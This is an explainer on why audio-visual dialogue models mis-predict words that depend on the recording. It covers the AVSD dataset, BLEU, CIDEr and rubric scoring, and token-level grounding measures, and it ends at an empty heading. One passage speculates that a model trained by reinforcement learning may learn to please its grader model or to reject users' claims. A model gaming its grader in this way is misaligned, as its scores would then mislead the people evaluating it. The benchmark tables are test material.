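# Why video and audio dialogue models get wrong the words that depend on the recording

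## How a model answers questions about a video or a sound recording

A video or audio dialogue model takes in a recording and answers questions about it in ordinary sentences. A user might ask what a man in a home video does with a towel, how many people are in the room, or whether a dog barks. Most words in a typical answer are easy to predict without the recording. The few that aren't, such as the name of an object, a colour, a number or a sound, contain the information the user wanted. Models often get these words wrong even when the rest of the sentence reads well.

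The task has four inputs: the video frames V, the sound track A, the dialogue history H and the current question Q. The dialogue history consists of the earlier questions and answers about the same recording, often with a written caption. The output is an answer Y, which the model writes as a sequence of tokens y₁ to y_T. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the four inputs and the tokens already in the answer. The program adds one token and repeats the step until the model produces a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, a formula that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *M2K-VDG*, write in nearly this form:

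$$P(Y \mid V, A, H, Q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid V, A, H, Q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The program can choose the most probable token at each step (greedy search), or extend several partial answers at once and choose the best one at the end (beam search). *Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog and Reasoning* (Shah, Geng and colleagues, 2021) describes both methods.

*Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) includes a good running example, a real dialogue about a man in a bedroom. In the third answer, the person who has watched the video says that the man picks up a towel and folds it. The fourth question is what he does with it, and the same person replies, "He just folds them and leaves them on the chair."

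To train a model on this exchange, researchers compare its probabilities with that reference answer. The penalty for each token is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.02 costs 3.91. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to bring the total down. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

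$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid V, A, H, Q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Higher perplexity means that the model found the correct words less likely. Suppose that each word of the towel answer is one token, and that a model gives 0.9 to nine of them and 0.02 to "chair". The perplexity is about 1.6. Had "chair" also received 0.9, it would be 1.1. Both figures look respectable, though the first model has no idea where the towels went. (Liu and colleagues use the name "perplexity" for the loss of a single token, without the average or the exponential.)

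During training, the model always continues from the correct earlier words, even if it would have written different ones. *Information-Theoretic Text Hallucination Reduction for Video-grounded Dialogue* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual setup, in which the model predicts each answer token from the video, the dialogue history, the question and the preceding tokens of the reference answer. When it has to predict "chair", for example, it has already been given "He just folds them and leaves them on the". In use, the model continues from its own words, so an early wrong token becomes part of the context for everything after it.

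### The AVSD dataset

The towel dialogue comes from AVSD (Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog), the standard dataset for this task. *Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog* (Alamri, Cartillier and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, which is built on Charades, a collection of home videos about 30 seconds long. Crowd workers wrote short scripts of everyday activity, and other workers filmed themselves acting them out. Alamri and colleagues then paired workers to discuss each clip by typing. The answerer watched the clip and read its script. The questioner saw only three still frames, from the beginning, middle and end, and asked ten questions to find out what happened in between. The dataset has 118,160 question-answer pairs about 11,816 videos, and the answers average 9.4 words.

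Questions about sound turn up in 57 per cent of the dialogues but make up a small share of the questions. *Context, Attention and Audio Feature Explorations for Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog* (2018) reports that words such as "hear" and "noise" appear in 12.38 per cent of the questions in the official training set.

Papers give different sizes for AVSD because it has several releases. The DSTC releases belong to the Dialog System Technology Challenges, a series of public competitions.

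| Release | Training dialogues | Validation dialogues | Test dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSD v1.0 | 7,985 | 1,863 | 1,968 |
| DSTC7 | 7,659 | 1,787 | 1,710 |
| DSTC8 | same as DSTC7 | same as DSTC7 | 1,710 (a different set) |
| DSTC10 | same as DSTC7 | same as DSTC7 | 1,804 |

Some early results are based on less data than any of these. *A Simple Baseline for Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog* (2019) reports scores on 733 dialogues from the validation set, because the test set did not yet include the reference answers.

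In the first two challenges, systems could use a human-written description of the clip along with the dialogue, and those that did scored much higher. Shah and colleagues point out that some descriptions contained parts of the answers, so a system could score without using the picture or the sound. For DSTC10, they withheld the descriptions at test time. Earlier scores may reflect how well systems used the text as much as how well they used the clip itself.

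### From separate features to omni models

Early systems converted the recording into lists of numbers before passing it to the language model. The baseline for DSTC7 used LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one element at a time. It had separate LSTMs for the question, the dialogue history and the video features, and another to write the answer. Researchers then moved to transformers already trained on large amounts of text. Yoon and colleagues used T5, an encoder-decoder model, in which one half turns the inputs into vectors and the other half writes the output. They also applied their method to an earlier system that used GPT-2, which has no separate encoder. Liu and colleagues used BART, another encoder-decoder, and gave it features from two existing networks, ActionCLIP for the picture and Wav2CLIP for the sound.

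In some of these designs, sound made up only a small part of the input. For each frame, Yoon and colleagues joined 2,048 numbers for appearance, 2,048 for motion and 128 for sound into one vector, so sound filled about 3 per cent of it. These systems were also small. Yoon and colleagues trained theirs in about five hours on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

Work in 2025 and 2026 centres on omni models, language models that take in video, sound and text together. *InteractiveOmni* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. A vision encoder and an audio encoder turn frames and sound into vectors, small adapter networks convert these to the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes everything as one sequence. In this model, one second of sound becomes 25 tokens, and an image tile of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 64.

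Qwen3-Omni, from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a shared time scale for sound and video. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), its audio encoder produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds of sound, and the sound and video frames both carry time positions in 80-millisecond steps, so the model can match a bang to the frame in which a door shuts. A component named the Thinker writes the text of the answer, so when the model names the wrong object, the error is in that text. A second component, the Talker, produces speech.

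Training now also involves more data and more stages. The main stage of Qwen3-Omni's pretraining used roughly 2 trillion tokens: 0.82 trillion from images, 0.77 trillion from audio, 0.57 trillion from text, and only 0.05 trillion from video together with its sound. For its successor, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives 0.29 trillion tokens of video with sound out of roughly 4 trillion, which is a larger share but still small. That model has hundreds of billions of parameters and accepts over ten hours of audio, or 400 seconds of high-definition video at one frame per second. Training also no longer relies only on cross-entropy on reference answers. Both Qwen models go through distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of other models or from its own better ones, and then through reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores for its answers. TechNode's *Alibaba’s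 Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026) reported the family's newest release in September 2026.

*OmniVChat* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) removes the typed question from the task. The user speaks to the camera, and the model has to find the question in the soundtrack and reply in text. The formula still holds, but Q is now part of A and V.

### Where each word of an answer comes from

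The towel answer shows how little of a sentence may depend on the recording. "He", "and", "on" and "the" come from grammar and the form of the question. A reply to "What does he do with it?" nearly always begins with "he", and "on the" must be followed by a noun or words leading to one. "Folds" appears in the previous answer, and the dialogue history makes clear what "them" refers to. "Just" is the answerer's own turn of phrase. The remaining words are "leaves" and "chair", since the three earlier exchanges don't mention that the man puts the towels down, or where. Unless a caption mentions the chair, a model can only get "chair" from the video.

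"Chair" is a grounded token, meaning an answer token whose correct value depends on the video or audio and not on the text alone. Liu and colleagues use the narrower term "anchor tokens" for answer tokens that are tied to the video, the audio or the dialogue history and that models often mispredict. The same word can be grounded at one point in a dialogue and not at another. "Towel" was grounded in the third answer because nobody had mentioned a towel yet. By the next question, the word was in the history, and a model could repeat it without any video.

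A model's language prior is what it would predict from the text alone. The first answer in the dialogue mentions a bedroom, so the language prior for the last word might well be "bed". Shah and colleagues give a plainer example, in which a model asked how many people are in the scene can answer "Two people" simply because that reply is frequent in the training data.

In one test on AVSD, models did almost as well with text alone as with text and video. Alamri and colleagues had models rank 100 candidate answers and recorded the average position of the correct one, where 1 is perfect. A model given only the question placed it at 7.63. Adding the dialogue history improved this to 4.72, and adding the video as well improved it only to 4.41. The gain from video was small partly because these were simple models with weak visual features from 2019. The gain from history was large because over half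 of the questions contain words such as "her" or "it" that refer to earlier turns.

Hallucination means content in an answer that the recording does not support or contradicts. A model that writes "bed" about the towel video has hallucinated. If a model writes "two people" because the phrase is common, and the clip does show two people, that is not hallucination, even though the model used the recording no more than the first one did. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used the video. The same problem affects an example from He and colleagues, in which a user remarks how festive everything looks and asks what pattern is on a mug. The scoring rules check for "reindeer", and then for "red" and "silhouette". All three are grounded tokens, but the word "festive" already makes a red reindeer a reasonable guess.

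### Three faults that look alike

A model can produce a wrong grounded token in at least three ways. One is by copying from the text. Yoon and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked what two people were wearing and answered "they both have black hair", using words from the dialogue history. They also used BLEU, a measure of word overlap, to compare answers with the input text. The models' incorrect answers overlapped with the input text more than the human reference answers did, as expected if copying caused many of the errors.

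A model can also infer sound from the picture, reporting music because a guitar is in view or speech because two people face each other. Some questions in AVSD expose this error. In one clip with two boys, the correct answer to whether they talk to each other is that someone speaks, but probably neither boy. Alamri and colleagues found a sign of this shortcut when they looked at sound questions separately. The correct answer had an average position (lower is better) of 6.91 for a model with only the question, 6.69 with the sound track added, and 6.52 with the video added instead. The best of the three had no access to sound, so its advantage must have come from the picture. The differences are small, and they are weak evidence about current models, but they show that the picture holds enough clues to sound for a model to learn from.

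A model can also misperceive the recording. Its answer then depends on the video or audio but gets a detail wrong, such as black instead of navy, or two knocks instead of three. Sometimes the detail is lost before the input reaches the language model. If a video is sampled at one frame per second, a quick gesture can fall between two frames.

A single wrong answer is seldom enough to identify the fault that produced it. Yoon and colleagues report a clip in which a woman is eating. When asked what kind of noise there was, their model answered "i can hear some noise". They thought it had copied from the history, and they also suspected that 128 numbers held too little information about the sound. Either explanation could be right, and the remedies differ, because better sound features don't help a model that doesn't use them. Telling the two apart requires changing the sound and checking whether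 the answer changes.

We need to explain why a model that writes fluent and mostly accurate sentences gets wrong the words that depend on the recording, and why training doesn't correct those words even though the reference answers contain the right ones.

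## Scoring whole answers, and marking the wrong words in them

Most AVSD results come from automatic scores based on the words a model's answer shares with answers that people wrote. This scoring is cheap and repeatable. But words such as "he" and "on the" also count towards the score, so an answer can name the wrong object and still score well.

### Counting shared words

AVSD researchers use four overlap scores: BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) gives formulas for all of them. The scores rely mostly on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

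BLEU-4 measures what share of the answer's n-grams also appear in the reference answer, for runs of one, two, three and four words. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, the score is

$$\text{BLEU-4} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor b penalises short answers. It equals 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer.

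Suppose a user asks what a man is wearing, and the reference answer is "he is wearing a blue shirt and jeans". One model gets the colour wrong and writes "he is wearing a red shirt and jeans". Another correctly writes "a blue shirt with jeans".

| | Wrong: "he is wearing a red shirt and jeans" | Correct: "a blue shirt with jeans" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 7/8 | 4/5 |
| Two-word runs | 5/7 | 2/4 |
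| Three-word runs | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| Four-word runs | 1/5 | 0/2 |
| Factor b | 1 | 0.55 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The wrong answer's four shares multiply to 1/16, whose fourth root is 0.5. The correct answer has no four-word run in common with the reference, so its product is zero. Smoothing, which adds a little to the counts, removes the zero, but the wrong answer still scores higher. If we add one to the counts for the longer runs, the wrong answer scores 0.59 and the correct one 0.29.

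How much a wrong word lowers the score also depends on its position. "Red" is in the middle of the sentence, so it breaks as many as four runs of a given length. A wrong word at the end breaks only one of each length, so "He is wearing a blue shirt and shorts" would score 0.84. In the towel dialogue, a model that wrote "He just folds them and leaves them on the bed" would score 0.88, although the correct word, "chair", was the main thing the user wanted to know.

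ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the reference and the answer contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score combines the fraction of the reference and the fraction of the answer that this series makes up. With the settings Chen and colleagues give, the wrong answer about the shirt scores 0.88 and the correct one 0.59. METEOR pairs words one to one, counts synonyms, shared word stems and paraphrases as matches, and lowers the score if the matched words are scattered. If we count only exact matches, the wrong answer scores higher on METEOR too, because it has seven matched words in two unbroken stretches, while the correct answer has four in two stretches.

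BLEU was meant for whole test sets. Chen and colleagues warn that it performs poorly on individual sentences, because long matches are rare. On a test set, the program adds up the counts from all answers before calculating the score, so one answer with no long matches has little effect. Even then, one of the wrong answer's five four-word runs matches, while neither of the correct answer's two does.

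### What six references change

The AVSD test sets have six reference answers per question, according to Yoon and colleagues and to *HEAR* (2023), which describes a method for making dialogue models use sound. This reduces the problem, because an n-gram earns credit if it appears in any reference, and b depends on the reference closest in length. If a second person had written "he has a blue shirt with jeans", the score of the correct answer above would rise from 0 to 0.67, while the wrong answer's would stay at 0.5.

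Adding references can also raise the score of a wrong answer. If another person had written "a blue shirt, jeans and a red cap", the run "a red" would match, and the score of the answer with the red shirt would rise to 0.54, because BLEU doesn't check that "red" describes the cap.

Six references also cover only some of the ways to phrase an answer. Chen and colleagues measured this with image captions by scoring one human caption against others for the same picture. The human captions got a BLEU-4 of 0.217 with five references and 0.471 with 40. The captions were no better in the second test, so the low first score came mostly from differences in wording.

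When Alamri and colleagues introduced AVSD, they avoided these scores, citing evidence that the scores agree poorly with human judgement, and had models rank candidate answers instead. Ranking avoids penalising a correct answer for its wording, but it doesn't test whether a model can write the correct word itself.

### Why CIDEr gives rare words more weight

CIDEr comes closest to a score for informative words. *CIDEr* (2014), the paper that introduced it, assumes that words common to all descriptions are less likely to carry visual information. The metric therefore weights each n-gram by how often it appears in the text and how few items in the test set have it in their references.

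$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{occurrences of the n-gram}}{\text{occurrences of all n-grams}} \times \log\frac{\text{items in the test set}}{\text{items whose references contain the n-gram}}$$

The program treats the weights of the answer and each reference as two vectors and measures how closely their directions match. It does this for runs of one to four words and averages the results over run lengths and references.

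In the shirt example, suppose that "wearing", "blue", "red", "shirt" and "jeans" each occur in the references for 2 per cent of the questions, and that the function words each occur in half. The second factor is then 3.9 for a content word and 0.7 for a function word. On single words alone, the correct answer now scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.76. The longer runs reverse this. If all of them have equal rarity, the averages are 0.37 for the correct answer and 0.54 for the wrong one. CIDEr narrows the gap in this example without closing it. (Chen and colleagues use a variant, CIDEr-D, that multiplies the result by ten and lowers it when the lengths differ, which is why published scores can exceed 1.)

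Rarity is also only a rough guide to which words depend on the recording. "Two" and "yes" can depend on it, but CIDEr gives them little weight because they occur in so many answers. An unusual phrase gets a high weight even if it has nothing to do with the recording.

### Short answers

Some datasets avoid the problem of wording by asking for very short answers. NExT-OE contains open-ended questions about videos, mostly of outdoor activities, and its answers have fewer than four words. Liu and colleagues scored their M2K-VDG system on it with WUPS, which gives credit for related words (the system got 29.16). WUPS uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. The similarity of two words depends on their depth d in the tree and on the depth of the narrowest category s that contains both:

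$$\text{similarity}(w_1, w_2) = \frac{2\,d(s)}{d(w_1) + d(w_2)}$$

This helps when a model writes "dog" and the reference is "puppy". It helps much less with grounded tokens, because a model that gets one wrong often picks another word of the same kind. If "red" and "blue" are both at depth 8, under a category at depth 7, their similarity is 0.88, so the wrong colour gets almost no penalty.

MUSIC-AVQA, a dataset of questions about musical performances, has one-word answers, so researchers can count how many are correct. Each answer is in effect a single word that depends on the recording, so accuracy measures how often a model gets such words right, though only for questions that one word can answer.

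Accuracy still may not show how a model found the word. In *PAVE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the video model LLaVA-OneVision on MUSIC-AVQA without sound, and it answered 75.4 per cent of the questions about sound correctly. Their system, also called PAVE, adds sound through a small adapter and reached 79.7 per cent. A reader who saw only the second figure might conclude that the model hears well, when most of that score was available from the picture and the question.

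### Current AVSD scores

Some recent CIDEr scores on AVSD are much higher than those of a few years ago. *Not All Modalities Are Equal* (Ding, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores for UniMVU, a system that uses the question to weight the picture and the sound before the language model writes its answer. The table shows the paper's results for models with 7 billion parameters, multiplied by 100 as in the original.

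| System | Input | CIDEr | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision trained on AVSD | video only | 124.9 | not reported |
| PAVE, as rerun by Ding and colleagues | video and sound | 151.6 | 38.5 |
| UniMVU, one model for six datasets | video and sound | 162.7 | 39.5 |
| UniMVU trained on AVSD alone | video and sound | 165.1 | 39.8 |

Ding and colleagues point out that UniMVU's lead over PAVE is larger in CIDEr than in ROUGE-L, and they suggest that UniMVU recovers more details from the recording. In one supporting example, PAVE wrote that a man walks into the room, and UniMVU added that he laughs at the picture on the wall. Their explanation is plausible because CIDEr gives more weight to rare words, but a model can also gain CIDEr points by matching the style of the reference answers more closely.

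The PAVE experiments suggest that answer style affects CIDEr scores a good deal. Before any training on AVSD, LLaVA-OneVision scored 70.6. Training on AVSD with video alone raised the score to 124.9, a gain of 54 points with no new source of information about the clip. Adding sound and the PAVE adapter raised it by another 28 points. Some of the first gain may come from better use of the picture, but much of it could come from learning the usual length and phrasing of AVSD answers, and CIDEr can't separate the two.

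Even the 28 points are hard to attribute to hearing. Only about 12 per cent of the questions in the AVSD training set contain words about sound. If the test questions are similar, and scores rose only on those questions, each would have had to gain about 226 points on average. More likely, the adapter or the sound helped with other questions too, perhaps by improving the wording of the answers.

Comparisons with older systems are even less reliable. *Grounding is All You Need?* (Qin, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports a CIDEr of 114.5 and a ROUGE-L of 57.1, on the same scale, for a system called DTGVD on the DSTC7 release. UniMVU's CIDEr is 44 per cent higher and its ROUGE-L 30 per cent lower. Better answers alone are unlikely to move the two scores so far in opposite directions, so the scoring procedures probably differ. Ding and colleagues used 1,000 test questions, while the DSTC7 test set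 has 1,710 dialogues. The number of references may also differ, and this can change the scores. In Chen and colleagues' test of human captions, going from five references to 40 raised ROUGE-L from 0.484 to 0.626. *HEAR* marks single-reference results separately for this reason.

Human ratings offer a partial check, because they are closer to what a user cares about but still apply to the whole answer. Kim, Galley and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge*, report that the winner at DSTC7 beat the baseline by 22 per cent in human ratings. Qin and colleagues had raters score accuracy and fluency from 1 to 5. DTGVD scored 4.22 for fluency and 3.68 for accuracy, while COST, an earlier system, scored 4.11 and 3.24. Both systems scored higher for fluency than for accuracy, and the difference between them was mainly in accuracy. Their CIDEr scores differed by only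 5.5 per cent.

### Marking the wrong words

People can instead read each answer and mark the wrong words. Nakada, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, did this for video captions, not for dialogue. They took 1,000 clips from each of two video collections and had two models, VideoLLaMA and VideoChat, describe every clip in one sentence, for a pool of 4,000 captions.

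Annotators first decided whether a caption contained any hallucination. If it did, they tagged each wrong word or phrase, then corrected it with the smallest possible substitution or deletion. The resulting HLVC dataset contains 1,167 captions, each with at least one tagged error.

Nakada and colleagues distinguish contradictory content, which conflicts with the video, from invented content, which a viewer can't verify from the video. In their example, a caption describes a man playing the drums in the school, but the video shows a woman playing them in a place the viewer can't identify. "Man" is contradictory and "in the school" is invented. The two errors may need different remedies, because the model could have found the correct word from the video in the first case but should have left the phrase out in the second.

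They then tested whether models could find the marked words in 500 of these captions. For tokens, they used precision P, the share of the model's marks that were right, and recall R, the share of the wrong tokens that it found. F0.5 combines the two and gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

They also measured span accuracy under two rules. Under the strict rule, a model has to mark exactly the same words as the annotators. Under the partial rule, an overlap of one token is enough, so "school" would count for "in the school".

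The best model was VideoLLaMA3, after training on this task. It had a precision of 68.6 per cent and a recall of 34.3 per cent, so it missed about two-thirds of the wrong tokens. Its F0.5 was 57.2. Its span accuracy was 30.1 per cent under the strict rule and 45.6 per cent under the partial rule. Its token accuracy was 82.9 per cent, but the published figures imply that only about 21 per cent of the tokens in these captions were wrong, so a program that marked nothing would have an accuracy of about 79 per cent.

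All the models in this test had 7 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models. But they do show that the choice of score matters, because when most tokens are correct, a method can miss nearly all the errors and still look accurate.

Nakada and colleagues also compared training on captions whose errors people had marked with training on captions into which a language model had inserted errors. With 500 examples each, VideoLLaMA3 reached an F0.5 of 55.6 with the human marks and 42.5 with the inserted errors. Matching the result from the 500 human-marked captions took about 5,000 captions with inserted errors.

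Other word-level datasets cover still images. *HalLoc* (2025) contains 155,000 samples with token-level marks, including answers to questions, and also relies on inserting wrong content into correct text. Knowing the position of every error in advance makes a dataset of this size practical, but inserted errors may differ from those models make. *HalLoc* reduces this risk by taking some of its wrong answers from models.

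*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) has people mark unsupported spans in answers to questions about images. They are told to mark content words rather than function words, and to avoid marking full sentences. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee of models that marks such spans automatically. Its five labels cover invented content, wrong descriptions of visible things, misread text, wrong counts and everything else. The models also have to estimate what share of a three-person panel would agree with each mark. People don't always agree on which words are wrong. If an answer says "two red cups" and the picture shows three pink ones, an annotator could mark one phrase or two separate words, and might accept "red".

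No published dataset appears to offer marks like these for dialogue about video or sound. In the nearest work in the AVSD literature, Liu and colleagues marked by hand the words that depend on the recording in a few reference answers, such as "yes" and "fridge" in an answer about a man walking out of the frame. The DSTC10 release of AVSD labels where in the clip the evidence for each turn is, but not which words need that evidence.

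### Scoring against a rubric

OmniVChat-Bench, which He and colleagues built to test models on spoken questions to a camera, comes closer to scoring the grounded tokens in a dialogue. Of its 2,800 dialogues, 2,550 have a single turn and 250 have several. The videos and rubrics are synthetic, and human inspectors checked that each clip shows the intended dialogue. Each rubric lists the facts a good reply should contain, in order of importance.

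For the question about the festive mug, Tier 0 requires a reply in English. Meeting this requirement earns no points, but a reply that fails it scores zero. Tier 1 requires "reindeer". Tier 2 has two criteria, that the pattern is red and that it is a silhouette. Tier 3 requires a relaxed tone. A reply earns points in a tier only if it has met every criterion in the tiers before it. The score is the number of points divided by the number of criteria outside Tier 0, which is four.

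A reply that mentions a brown reindeer silhouette gets one point each for "reindeer" and "silhouette", and scores 0.5. It can't earn the point for tone because it missed the colour. "A red snowflake" scores zero even though red is correct. Wording hardly matters, since the grader is instructed to accept any phrasing with the right meaning. If a rubric for the shirt example had "blue" in Tier 1, the answer with the red shirt would score zero and "a blue shirt with jeans" would get full credit for the colour.

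Rubrics also miss some errors, because they mostly check for required facts and a model can add false details without losing marks. A reply that described the reindeer correctly and then praised a candle that isn't there could still get full marks, though a person marking spans would catch the candle.

The benchmark has an anti-hallucination category. In some of its dialogues, users ask about an object that isn't in view, and the model should say so. In others, users claim something that contradicts the picture, and the model should correct them. The table gives the scores in this category next to the average over all 17 subcategories.

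| Model | Anti-hallucination | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.637 | 0.607 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.604 | 0.640 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 0.570 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.361 | 0.533 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 0.330 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.300 | 0.405 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.200 | 0.304 |
| JoyAI-VL-Interaction | 0.194 | 0.431 |
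| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.186 | 0.465 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.103 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct after training | 0.667 | 0.652 |

The last row shows the effect of reinforcement learning on 5,600 other synthetic dialogues. The model wrote four replies to each, and training made the better ones more likely. The reward was the rubric score plus smaller bonuses for format, brevity and style. The anti-hallucination score rose from 0.186 to 0.667, the largest gain of the five categories. He and colleagues also trained a version without the brevity bonus, and its anti-hallucination score was 0.733.

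They kept the vision and audio encoders frozen during this training. If the gain reflects better use of the recording, the encoders must already have been supplying much of the information that the language model was failing to use. But a model could also improve in this category by learning to reject what users tell it. Some evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In the category that tests whether the model links speech to the correct objects and people, where constantly rejecting users' claims wouldn't help, the score rose from 0.573 to 0.713. On 360 dialogues recorded by people, the average rose from 0.402 to 0.632, though the published average combines both types of anti-hallucination question with ten other subcategories.

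### Whether the graders agree

The grader, a language model named Qwen3.7-Max, is given the reply and the criteria but not the video, and marks which criteria the reply meets. To test how much the choice of grader affects the results, He and colleagues had six models grade the same replies from Gemini-3.7-Flash. Pairs of graders agreed on 87.8 to 96.5 per cent of the criteria. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when two graders always agree, ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. Pairs gave the same final score to between 65.8 and 88.7 per cent of replies.

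In the anti-hallucination category, the six graders' scores ranged from 0.585 to 0.644. That spread of 0.059 is nearly as large as the range of the four Gemini models in the table, so the order of those models in this category means little. The gain from training is about eight times the spread. However, the six graders didn't grade the trained model's replies, and Qwen3.7-Max had supplied the reward during its training, so the model may have learned to write in a way that this grader accepts.

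Agreement between graders also can't reveal a mistake in the criteria. If the rubric had the wrong colour, all six graders would mark a correct reply as wrong. When He and colleagues prepared the human recordings, they had models write three captions for each clip, and a person then corrected the facts. One of the captions left out the user's speech in 62 of the 360 clips. The merged records included it, but such errors show why someone has to check the facts against the recording before a grader uses them.

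### What each method can detect

| Method | A wrong colour in a long answer | A correct answer in other words | A false detail nobody asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L | small loss, partly dependent on position | often a large loss | small loss |
| CIDEr | larger loss if the colour is rare | often a large loss | loss depends on rarity |
| WUPS | made for short answers; partial credit for a similar colour | credit for related words | made for short answers |
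| Accuracy | one-word answers only; counts as an error | counts as an error unless the program accepts synonyms | one-word answers only |
| Human span marking | marked | not marked | marked |
| Rubric | loses a point if the rubric mentions the colour | full credit | usually no loss |

Of these methods, only span marking can locate any wrong word, and it is the one dialogue research lacks. None of the methods can distinguish a lucky guess from an answer based on the recording. When creating their dialogues, He and colleagues try to prevent such guesses by checking that a question needs the picture and that the sound alone doesn't give away the answer, but the mug question passed these checks despite its hint.

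## Comparing each word's probability with and without the recording

A model's probabilities can show which words in its answer were guesses, even though the answer itself doesn't. Suppose a model gives "chair" a probability of 0.60 with the towel video and 0.05 without it. The video then accounts for most of the model's confidence in that word. If the probability is 0.60 both times, the text was enough to predict the word. Researchers can make this comparison for any word, including one the model would never have written, by feeding the model an answer one token at a time and recording the probability of each next token.

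Liu and colleagues brought this idea to AVSD in 2024. They first measured the loss of each token in reference answers and found that a few tokens in a sentence had a much higher loss than the rest. These were often the anchor tokens, the words tied to the recording or the dialogue history. The high-loss words also differed between models given the same inputs, so a list of difficult words made with one model may not suit another. The evidence for this comes from individual example answers, without counts over a test set.

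### Two ways to find anchor tokens

Liu and colleagues proposed two scores for finding these tokens. Both use K, for "knowledge", which stands for the video, the audio and the dialogue history together. The first score is the loss itself:

$$W_P = -\log P(y_t \mid K, Q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The second needs two models. One learns to answer from the question alone, and the other from the question and K. The score is the gap between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the same token:

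$$W_{CF} = \left|\log P_1(y_t \mid Q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \log P_2(y_t \mid K, Q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right|$$

CF stands for "counterfactual", because the first model shows what the prediction would have been without the knowledge.

In the answer about the man walking out of the frame, people had marked "yes" and "fridge" as dependent on the knowledge. The loss picked out "fridge" but missed "yes" and wrongly added "him" and "toward". W_CF picked out exactly the two words people had marked.

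Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A model with only the question might give "yes" a probability of 0.50, and a model with the video might give it 0.95. The second model's loss is 0.05, so W_P gives the word little weight, but W_CF is 0.64. Both models might give "toward" a probability of 0.10, since the sentence could continue in many ways. Its loss is 2.30 and its W_CF is zero.

Liu and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the loss. Training noise affects it, so it can pick out different words from one run to the next, and it combines the effects of all the inputs. They expected the subtraction in W_CF to remove the noise, but it can only remove what the two models share, and two models trained separately also differ by chance.

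In W_CF, the knowledge also includes the dialogue history, so a high value doesn't have to come from the video or the sound. In the towel dialogue, "folds" is already in the previous answer. A model with only the question might give the word a probability of 0.01, and a model that also has the history might give it 0.50 by copying. W_CF would then be 3.91, a very high score for a word that needed no video. Liu and colleagues note that changing the inputs of the first model makes the score specific to one source. If the first model also received the history, the difference would reflect only the video and the sound.

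In the experiments, giving extra weight in training to words with a high W_CF raised AVSD scores more than using the loss did. This result agrees with the fridge example, but it is only indirect evidence that words with a high W_CF are the ones that depend on the recording.

### Why a high loss is not always an error

The loss measures how unlikely one particular wording is under the model. Suppose the reference answer ends in "sofa", and the model gives "couch" a probability of 0.60 and "sofa" 0.30. The loss on "sofa" is 1.20, more than twice the 0.51 it would be if the two probabilities were reversed, even though both words name the same piece of furniture.

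Other high losses come from the reference writer's choices. In the towel answer, a model has no way to predict "just", because most people would have left it out. The writer may also mention a detail nobody asked for, such as that the chair is wooden. A model that expected "chair" at that point gets a high loss on "wooden", even though its own answer would have been correct.

Some of a model's word choices are close to random. *MMFlash* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to predict a larger model's next words, to speed up the larger model. It gave less weight to tokens for which the larger model had several nearly equal candidates, because a small model can't learn to predict which one the larger model will pick.

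Uncertainty has the same weakness when used as a sign of grounding. Researchers usually measure it as entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) developed *Video-KTR*, a method for training models to reason about videos. They found high entropy at words such as "however" and "wait", where the reasoning could go in several directions, and argue that entropy alone can't separate dependence on the video from general difficulty. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for still images, where the high-entropy tokens were mostly expressions for checking, correcting and analysing. Removing the image changed the model's internal state less at these tokens than at the tokens whose internal vectors were most similar to those of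 the image.

A low loss doesn't prove that a model used the recording. A model that has learned to answer "two people" regardless of the recording may give "two" a probability of 0.90, for a loss of only 0.11.

### Dependence scores from a single model

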